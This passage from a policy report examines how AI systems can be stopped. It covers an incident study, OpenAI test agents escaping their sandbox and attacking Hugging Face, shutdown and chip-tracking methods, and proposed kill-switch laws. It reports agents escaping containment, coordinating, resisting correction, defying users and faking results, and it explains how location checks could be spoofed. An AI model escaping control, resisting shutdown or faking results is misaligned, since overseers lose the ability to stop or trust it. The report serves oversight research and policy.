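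Only six of the agentic systems with technical gaps were software agents, so the study is weak evidence about an agent like the hospital group's. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

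### How reliable the figures are

In 80% of incidents, the models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, and in 60% they gave the same answer about whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases have the same answer, as they do here, but 0.32 is still poor.

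The main result holds in the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% of which involved no stop. Errors that both models made are a bigger concern than their disagreements. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had picked mostly difficult cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but no human independently coded the whole set.

The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases classed as missing authority. Without those 249, missing authority still outnumbers missing technology by 257 to 126. But Perez also accepts in the rules that nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears.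 Counting the 249 as technical gaps for that reason would reverse the result, putting missing technology ahead by 375 to 257.

Perez's own test was milder. He reclassified only 78 disputed cases, which left the legal share at 68% or more.

The rule has less effect on the contrast between physical and other harms, since few deepfakes injure anyone physically. That contrast is large, but Perez had not planned the comparison, and it rests on only 64 physical incidents. The models' labels also matched less often for a system's autonomy than for what had stopped it.

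Judging whether someone could have stopped a system means imagining events that did not happen. None of the 1,213 incidents was coded as impossible to stop, even in principle. That standard is generous enough that "possible" may include stops that would have needed years of engineering or a treaty between several countries.

The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. Half of them date from 2024 or later, and deepfakes attract more coverage than failures that stay inside a company. Reporters may miss a stop that happens after they publish. The 80% figure describes publicised harms, and the share for all AI failures could be quite different.

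### The Hugging Face incident

Perez's data end two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack.

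The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traces suspicious internal activity to the test; on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required | Not yet affected by this attack |
| 5–7 July | Takes a compromised internal service offline, then resumes its cyber tests | Not yet affected by this attack |
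| 11–13 July | Does not know about the intrusion | Agents break into part of its systems |
| 16–17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Announces that it has removed an unknown AI attacker |
| 19–20 July | Investigates an internal alert, finds the connection and stops the tests | Confirms that both companies have found the same stolen credentials |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the research model and related versions | Continues its investigation |

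OpenAI had the means to halt the agents throughout, and it needed nobody's permission because it had developed the models and was running the test. But it did not understand what the agents were doing. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test.

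OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The decision on 27 June now looks like the clearest missed opportunity, because the responders already knew which test the activity came from, and ending the tests then would probably have prevented the break-in.

Hugging Face also had authority, but only over its own systems. It closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, none of which required knowing whose agents they were. It could not halt the agents themselves, and it did not know whom to ask to do so.

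Hugging Face had difficulty even investigating the attack. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A victim that depended entirely on hosted models might have needed days to work out what to shut off.

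Hugging Face's defence was only part of the reason the activity on its infrastructure stopped, although OpenAI's first statement (2026) credited the company with detecting and stopping it. Wijk and colleagues found that the activity had already dropped significantly by 12 July, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack was not producing the intended results. The defence still mattered, because the agents copied some of Hugging Face's source code on 13 July, but the company may have faced a weaker attack by the time it responded.

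Other agents kept running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in its tests were taking control of more of its own research systems, which set off the alert that finally led to a halt. A victim can protect itself while the same developer's agents keep doing damage elsewhere.

Public authorities were also poorly placed to stop the agents. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Paganini (2026), in Security Affairs, summarises a Reuters report that the FBI had been alerted well before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Even with a judge's help, investigators would have struggled to order a shutdown before they knew which company was running the agents.

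OpenAI controlled the models but was slow to shut them down. It stopped the cyber test on 20 July, and staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. But on 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. A developer with many experimental copies may not know where all of them are.

The case does not fit neatly into Perez's categories. OpenAI could have stopped the test but did not do so in time, while Hugging Face carried out a partial stop of its own, and a single code would record only one of these. Technical means were missing in 30 of the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, whereas OpenAI already had them. Better detection would have helped, as it would have with the mall robot, but so would a more cautious decision about the alert in June.

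OpenAI has since changed who must act on a warning. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff may end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also plans to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that staff did not always know.

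### Lawsuits and unreported incidents

Two lawsuits have followed. One asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says that suit is without merit. California filed the other on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

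California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites NBC News. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has separately documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

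If the complaint is accurate, about two-thirds of OpenAI's incidents could not have entered a public database. Staff may have halted many of those within minutes or failed to notice them for weeks.

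## How far a remote shutdown reaches

A remote shutdown works only if the command reaches the system, the system accepts it, and no other copy continues the work. It should also leave unfinished work in a safe state.

### What a shutdown needs

An IT manager at the Spanish hospital group who wants to stop the booking agent from home needs a live connection to the account or machine that controls it. She also needs authority over that account or machine, which in practice means an administrator's password or key. A night-shift nurse may notice that the agent is double-booking operating theatres, but probably has no such access.

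The manager then has to know about every running copy. There might be a main copy, a standby in another region and a test copy that a contractor forgot to close. OpenAI overlooked a running version of its research model after the Hugging Face break-in. Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that a sufficiently capable system may resist attempts to stop it.

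The agent also needs a safe state to stop in. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with an industrial plant, which its operators must shut down in sequence. The booking agent is more like the plant, because if it has cancelled six operations and not yet rebooked them, an instant stop leaves six patients without a date. The manager should block new changes, let the agent finish or reverse the current ones, and then cut its access.

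Some systems have a dead man's switch, which stops them unless they keep receiving permission to run. Google's connected on-premises product works this way. A system with an ordinary remote off switch would keep running if it lost its connection, because the shutdown command could not reach it.

### The main methods

| Method | Who can use it | Speed | What else stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
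| Revoking accounts and keys | Whoever issued them, and often the operator | Seconds to hours | Other programs using the same account | Open sessions may continue |
| Stopping inference servers | Whoever administers them, often the cloud host | Seconds to minutes | Other customers on the same servers | The copy restarts, or work moves to another site |
| Letting a licence expire | Whoever signs the renewals | Days to a year | Everything under the licence | The operator removes the check |
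| Withholding decryption keys | Whoever holds the keys | At the next restart | Other files locked with the same key | A copy already in memory keeps running |
| Disabling chips | Whoever controls the chips' permissions | Depends on the design | Every program on those chips | Most proposals need new hardware or firmware |
| Cutting power | Data-centre company or utility | Instant at the machine, slower from the grid | Everything on the circuit or in the building | Generators take over |

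Revoking a key is usually the best first step, because the operator can cut the agent off from one tool without affecting the rest of the hospital's software. But many cloud services also give programs temporary credentials that stay valid for hours, so an administrator who deletes the main key has to cancel those too.

Large services use software that automatically replaces failed copies, so an engineer who stops one copy on a server may see another start within a minute. To shut the service down, the engineer has to set that software to run no copies, and do the same at every site.

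A software licence can expire on a machine with no network connection. The developer supplies a signed file with an end date, and the program checks that date against the machine's clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for existing AI chips, in which a regulator signs each licence and the operator of an isolated machine receives it on a physical drive. Expiry can stop a system that no remote command can reach, but the date has to be set in advance, and it takes effect whether or not anyone still wants the system to stop. In December 2018, for example, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day.

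Weights can be stored in encrypted form, but the machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model. A developer that withholds the key therefore prevents the next start but does not interrupt the current run. The operator might also copy the decrypted weights. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to prevent this copying even when the operator owns the machine. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version, so a developer shouldn't rely on such protection against a government with a good laboratory.

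Cutting the power is the crudest method, and it may also be slow when done from outside the building. Data centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running through a power cut, often with enough fuel for a day or more, so a model might still be running the morning after a utility disconnects the site.

### Electric buses in Norway

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, tested whether a foreign maker could interfere with its buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL into a mountain that blocked outside signals. Although people drive these buses, the test is useful evidence about machines that depend on a maker's software.

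Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive software updates over the air, while the Dutch bus could not. Yutong also had access to the bus's battery and power supply control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Yutong could not watch passengers through them.

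Yutong rejected the finding, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics, not the driving controls. The two accounts partly concern different things, since a company can have remote access to a system and a policy of not using it. Ruter found that the access existed but did not report that anyone had used it to stop a bus.

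Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reports that Ruter had more than 100 Yutong buses and that nobody could drive them remotely. The Danish transport company Movia relayed the Norwegian advisers' view that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, wherever they are made. The Dutch bus was less exposed to interference by its maker because it was less connected.

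Ruter kept the buses. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter could isolate it easily. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus, and developing firewalls and stricter purchasing rules. Delaying updates is better than blocking them permanently because the bus still gets software fixes. It also moves the final decision from the maker to the operator, provided the operator's staff can tell a harmful update from a harmless one.

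The experts Ruter consulted expect this to become harder as makers add driver assistance and connect more of a bus's systems to one another. They also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The provider has since fixed them, but a hacker could have posed a threat through such a platform even if Yutong never intended to misuse it.

### Harvesters from Melitopol

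In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and that the dealership could track it by GPS. The new holders could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed contact, and it is not clear whether Deere or its dealer sent the command.

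The lock worked because the machines were still connected and needed Deere's software to start, but it did not bring them back. According to the same contact, the people holding the machines were looking for someone who could bypass the lock, and they could still sell them for parts. A developer that disabled stolen AI servers would get much the same result, except that the thieves could also copy any unencrypted weights and run them on other machines.

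### Checking where a chip is

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips need to know where the chips end up, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

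A remote check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a "landmark" server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

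A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have routed the signal indirectly to hide the location. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could use unusually fast private cables to make a distant chip look closer. This works against a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not against one that calculates the maximum distance from the speed of light. A smuggler could defeat even the second system by taking over a landmark server, or by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a machine near the landmark.

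The checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The main gap is that a chip can respond only once someone has installed and connected it, so the method would miss a chip diverted from a warehouse until it failed to appear where it should. They suggest adding inspections, or random requests to deliver a particular chip to a US embassy within a day or two.

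### Switching a chip off

Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it. In the most detailed off-switch design that Ansari reviews, the researcher James Petrie proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a circuit the chip needs and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A signed licence refills the allowance. If no licence arrives, the allowance runs out, the block stops its circuit, and the chip starts to make errors that render it useless. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

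Having many blocks makes it harder for an owner to remove them all, but they are spread over the chip's surface and no single casing protects them. A rival design puts the controls in one sealed processor, which is easier to protect but would be a single point of failure. In some versions of this design, the chip destroys its own fuses if someone tries to open the seal.

Neither design is ready. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development, and cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A remote shutdown ordered in 2027 therefore could not affect most of the chips now in data centres. New firmware might add a simpler licence to some existing chips sooner, but the licence keys may not be secure against an owner who can take the hardware apart.

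Location checks could also be used to disable chips without a separate command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that enter a restricted mode if they cannot confirm through landmarks that they are in an approved location. Whoever ran the landmarks could disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. The paper suggests hiding each chip's identity from the landmarks, or letting chips accept confirmation from several states. With the second approach, a data centre in Riyadh might keep running even if the operators of the American landmarks refused to respond, as long as another accepted state's landmark confirmed its location.

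### The security arguments

Nvidia's August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes both secret backdoors and compulsory off-switches. It argues that hackers who took control of a built-in switch could disable the chips in hospital scanners or air-traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access weakened users' trust.

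The statement's strongest argument is about the danger of a single point of failure. The public knew the Clipper Chip gave the government access, so openness alone would not have fixed its design. The argument is weaker against arrangements that require permission from several parties, though Ansari finds that nobody has worked one out in detail. He considers the political objection to remote disabling more serious than the technical one, because many states would not accept chips that a foreign government could turn off.

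Supporters of tracking also make a security argument. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that campaigns for location checks, says that without them the government must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept smuggling. With reliable checks, the Center argues, the government could allow more sales to honest customers and focus its inspectors on suspicious ones.

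These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the risk Nvidia describes arises when a failed check can also disable the chip. A hacker who broke into a service that only tracks chips could steal or falsify location records, but the hospital scanners would keep working. A government could get much of the benefit against smuggling from tracking alone, but it would still need inspectors, police or a cooperative foreign government to recover the chips.

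### US legislation in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Trump administration had discussed the act and two related measures with lawmakers by 11 November but had not endorsed them. Eastland reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill.

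The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A July draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have accepted periodic audits, certification by an American company that kept control of the chips, or checks by landmark servers. If the final text keeps those options, some exporters could comply without changing the chips. A requirement to track chips would not in itself give the government a way to switch them off.

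Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

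Nvidia says that its location-tracking software can only read data and cannot change how a chip works. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that Nvidia could not switch off its chips even if it discovered them in China. The customer also installs the software, so a smuggler could leave it out. Nvidia might then notice that a chip had stopped reporting, but it would not know where the chip was.

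### Downloaded weights and isolated networks

Model weights contain no program that contacts the developer, and free software from many sources can run them. A developer could add a licence check to its own software, but users could load the weights into a different program. Some capable models also need little hardware. OpenAI designed the larger of its two gpt-oss models to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so stopping every copy could mean finding thousands of machines.

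If an operator rents its machines, the cloud host can still stop them, but it first has to know what they are running. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and recognising training is easier than telling which model is answering questions. A host could search its customers' disks for a known model's weight file, but even a slight change to the weights would produce a file that no longer matches. A customer that loses its account can also move to another host or divide its work among several.

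An isolated network can also put a system beyond the developer's reach, because the system may need nothing from outside to run. Anthropic was in this position with the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. The people who run the building can still turn the machines off, and an expiring licence can still stop the software if the operator cannot bypass it.

A government that tried to stop such a system by withholding spare parts would wait years for enough chips to fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a hospital with eight chips would expect to replace one about every 28 years, and a company with 35,000 would lose about 160 a year. Fans, power supplies and disks may fail sooner, and a less careful operator would probably lose more chips.

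### Limits, rollback and partial suspension

A party that controls a hosted model can often reduce harm without shutting the model down. In a 2023 paper, *Deployment Corrections*, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described how a developer can block particular users, limit how many requests they send, remove a capability such as access to tools, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. They borrowed the approach from cybersecurity, where companies prepare such responses before an incident. They did not extend it to open-weight models, because a developer could hardly enforce such limits on them.

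Claude Fable 5 had a limit of this kind from its release. According to Perez, it diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A user with a harmless question could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

A *rollback* returns a model to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Reversing a change safely can therefore take longer than switching a model off, and the developer must have kept an earlier version that still works with its customers' software.

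Slowing a chip can have the same effect as shutting it down. Ansari describes a proposal under which a chip with an expired licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. If speed fell in proportion, an answer that normally took ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes, which would effectively shut down a booking agent that reads hundreds of letters a day.

Partial suspension would suit the hospital group better. The group could let the agent keep reading referral letters and proposing bookings, but require a clerk to enter each booking in the schedule. The theatres would fill more slowly, but the group would keep the agent's logs and could compare its proposals with the clerks' decisions. It could then restore the agent's permissions one department at a time. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, even though the US government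 and Anthropic restored Mythos and Fable in stages.

No published study appears to have compared these responses across real incidents. A limit is the wrong choice if nobody understands what the agent is doing, because it may leave open the route that is causing the harm.

### Whether operators can stop their agents, or manage without them

The most quoted figure on readiness comes from Kiteworks, which sells data-security software and so benefits from finding that organisations are unprepared. It surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. That 79% would include an organisation that could revoke an agent's password but had never practised doing so.

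There is less independent evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, compiled by academic researchers, examined 30 widely used agents and found several with no documented way to stop them once they were running. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Some products may have controls that their documentation omits, but operators who don't know about these controls will have trouble using them in an emergency.

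People also fail to use clearly marked controls. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. Most ways of stopping an AI agent require a password or expert knowledge, which the button did not, so a hospital should decide in advance which staff may stop the agent and have them practise.

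Preparing to stop an agent also means preparing for somebody else to do its work. In 2025, researchers at four Polish endoscopy centres reported on doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that staff who lose an AI system will do the task as well as they did before they had it.

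Security executives quoted by ITPro recommend listing every process that relies on a model, along with its supplier and connected data, and preparing an alternative for the most important processes. Their companies sell security products, but the list takes little work to make and also helps an operator find forgotten copies. For the hospital group, a second model would cover the loss of Claude but not a fault in the booking system. If clerks booked theatres by hand one day a month, they would keep the skill, and the group would learn how many operations it could schedule without AI.

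## Proposed shutdown laws and the dispute over who should hold the power

A company usually decides for itself whether to build an off switch into an AI system and when to use it. Lawmakers in California and Washington want to require the switch, and their newer proposals would also let officials order a company to use it.

### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them fine-tuned with more than $10 million of computing power. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version that the developer controlled, but not copies in other people's hands.

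Under the bill, a cloud host that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would also have needed a way to shut off that customer's machines. But officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves. If a company broke the law, the state's attorney general would have had to sue.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost, even when their use was harmless. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* quotes him conceding that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

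### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a halt through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, so the government would not get a switch of its own.

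The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so the official who issues the orders would also help decide who can receive them.

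Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
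- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last category is very broad. Suppose the hospital group tells its agent to keep the operating theatres busy, and the agent starts postponing long operations because short ones fill the schedule more neatly. Nobody intended that goal, so the agent's behaviour arguably meets the definition even if no patient is harmed. The main safeguard is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a sensible secretary would leave this case to the hospital.

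However, the definition is narrow in requiring the secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred", so strong evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster is not enough. The low threshold for concealment partly makes up for this, because a model that hides its actions from a monitor triggers the power even if nobody has been hurt yet.

The exception for testing is a bigger problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cited the escape of OpenAI's agents from a cybersecurity test as a reason for the bill. However, the draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and it may not cover the escape. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the agents were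 still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research, and sold nothing, would not be a covered company.

### What happens after an order

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. CISA would then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Perez found that almost every law already in force lacks a duty to preserve evidence. Under the bill, this duty also leaves the weights with the company, so the government could halt a model but not seize or repurpose it.

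The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary does not answer, the request is denied. An order could therefore keep a model offline for a week before the department's review ends. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not prevent that court from suspending an order while it considers the case, but in April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

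Only the company can use these procedures. A hospital that depends on the model is entitled to notice, where practicable, but has no right to object. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the section on emergency orders requires only that the response fit the incident. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must prove to restart its model, so the model could stay off indefinitely if the secretary did nothing.

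Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours, and might prefer to pay while it fought the order. The secretary could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

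Another clause weakens the penalties. Under the bill, a failure caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report, but a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

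### Whom an order would reach

A shutdown order would work best against a developer that serves its own model, because the same company would receive the order and control the servers. If another company runs the model, the developer would need that company's help. For example, to be sure of meeting its duty to stop inference, Anthropic would probably need a contract requiring AWS to switch off Claude on Bedrock when asked.

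The secretary might also be able to order AWS to do so directly. AWS operates the copies of Claude on Bedrock and offers them through a hosted service, so it would be covered if it earned $500 million a year from "such technology". The bill is unclear on whether that phrase means one model or every covered model AWS sells. Smaller resellers would probably fall below the threshold either way. A host that only rents out servers probably does not "operate" the models on them, so the bill gives the secretary no clear power over it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required some of these hosts to have an off switch.

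The bill would not cover a hospital or the Pentagon if it ran its own copy, because neither offers the model to anyone else. A software company that built a product on a covered model and sold it online could be covered, but only if its revenue was large enough. An order to the developer would not affect a disconnected copy in any of these organisations.

The bill also covers foreign companies. A Chinese developer that earned enough from a hosted model could receive an order, but the US would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Even if the developer complied, copies of an open-weight model would keep running on other people's machines. According to a news article republished by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, officials were already debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The secretary would have to consider how developers release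 their weights when updating the definitions, so later rules could treat open-weight models differently, though they could not recall copies already released.

When the bill was introduced, Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill has not passed. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

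### California's plan of November 2026

After agents from several companies escaped their tests, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. In September 2026 he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which cited AI agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reported that officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law.

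The resulting plan is 85 pages long, and Newsom presented it in Washington as "a template" for federal law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Companies would have to develop containment protocols, have them verified, and obey a state order to shut down immediately in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

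The state would act only if the company did not. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that it would also apply when the company is unable to act, and gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples of dangers serious enough to qualify. The plan would let the state act on an imminent catastrophic threat, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires that one of its listed incidents has already occurred.

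An order would stay in force while the company appealed. This prevents a developer from keeping a dangerous model running by filing a lawsuit, but it means a mistaken order would do more harm. A federal court could still suspend an order that it thought violated the US Constitution or federal law, because a state cannot remove that power.

California's proposal handles cloud hosts better than the federal bill does. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Anthropic and AWS would therefore have to agree in advance on who switches off Claude on Bedrock. Independent experts would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the proposal, copies already on independent servers would be hard to stop, and a complete shutdown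 would be a last resort.

Officials also need evidence before they can order anything. The plan would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and would have independent auditors assess developers continuously. Auditors have a conflict of interest if the developers choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The plan suggests that state officials might assign the auditors instead.

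Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state can act sooner than Congress, where supporters would have to overcome a presidential veto, and that AI companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. He considers a court challenge the main threat. Companies could argue that a California order halting a model worldwide burdens commerce in the rest of the country. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states. California could cite that ruling, but the cases differ because pork producers could still sell elsewhere, while a developer that had to stop its servers could not.

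The plan is not yet a bill. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. Most California laws take effect the following January, but an urgent measure can take effect at once if two-thirds of each house supports it. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats.

### Rival bills in Congress

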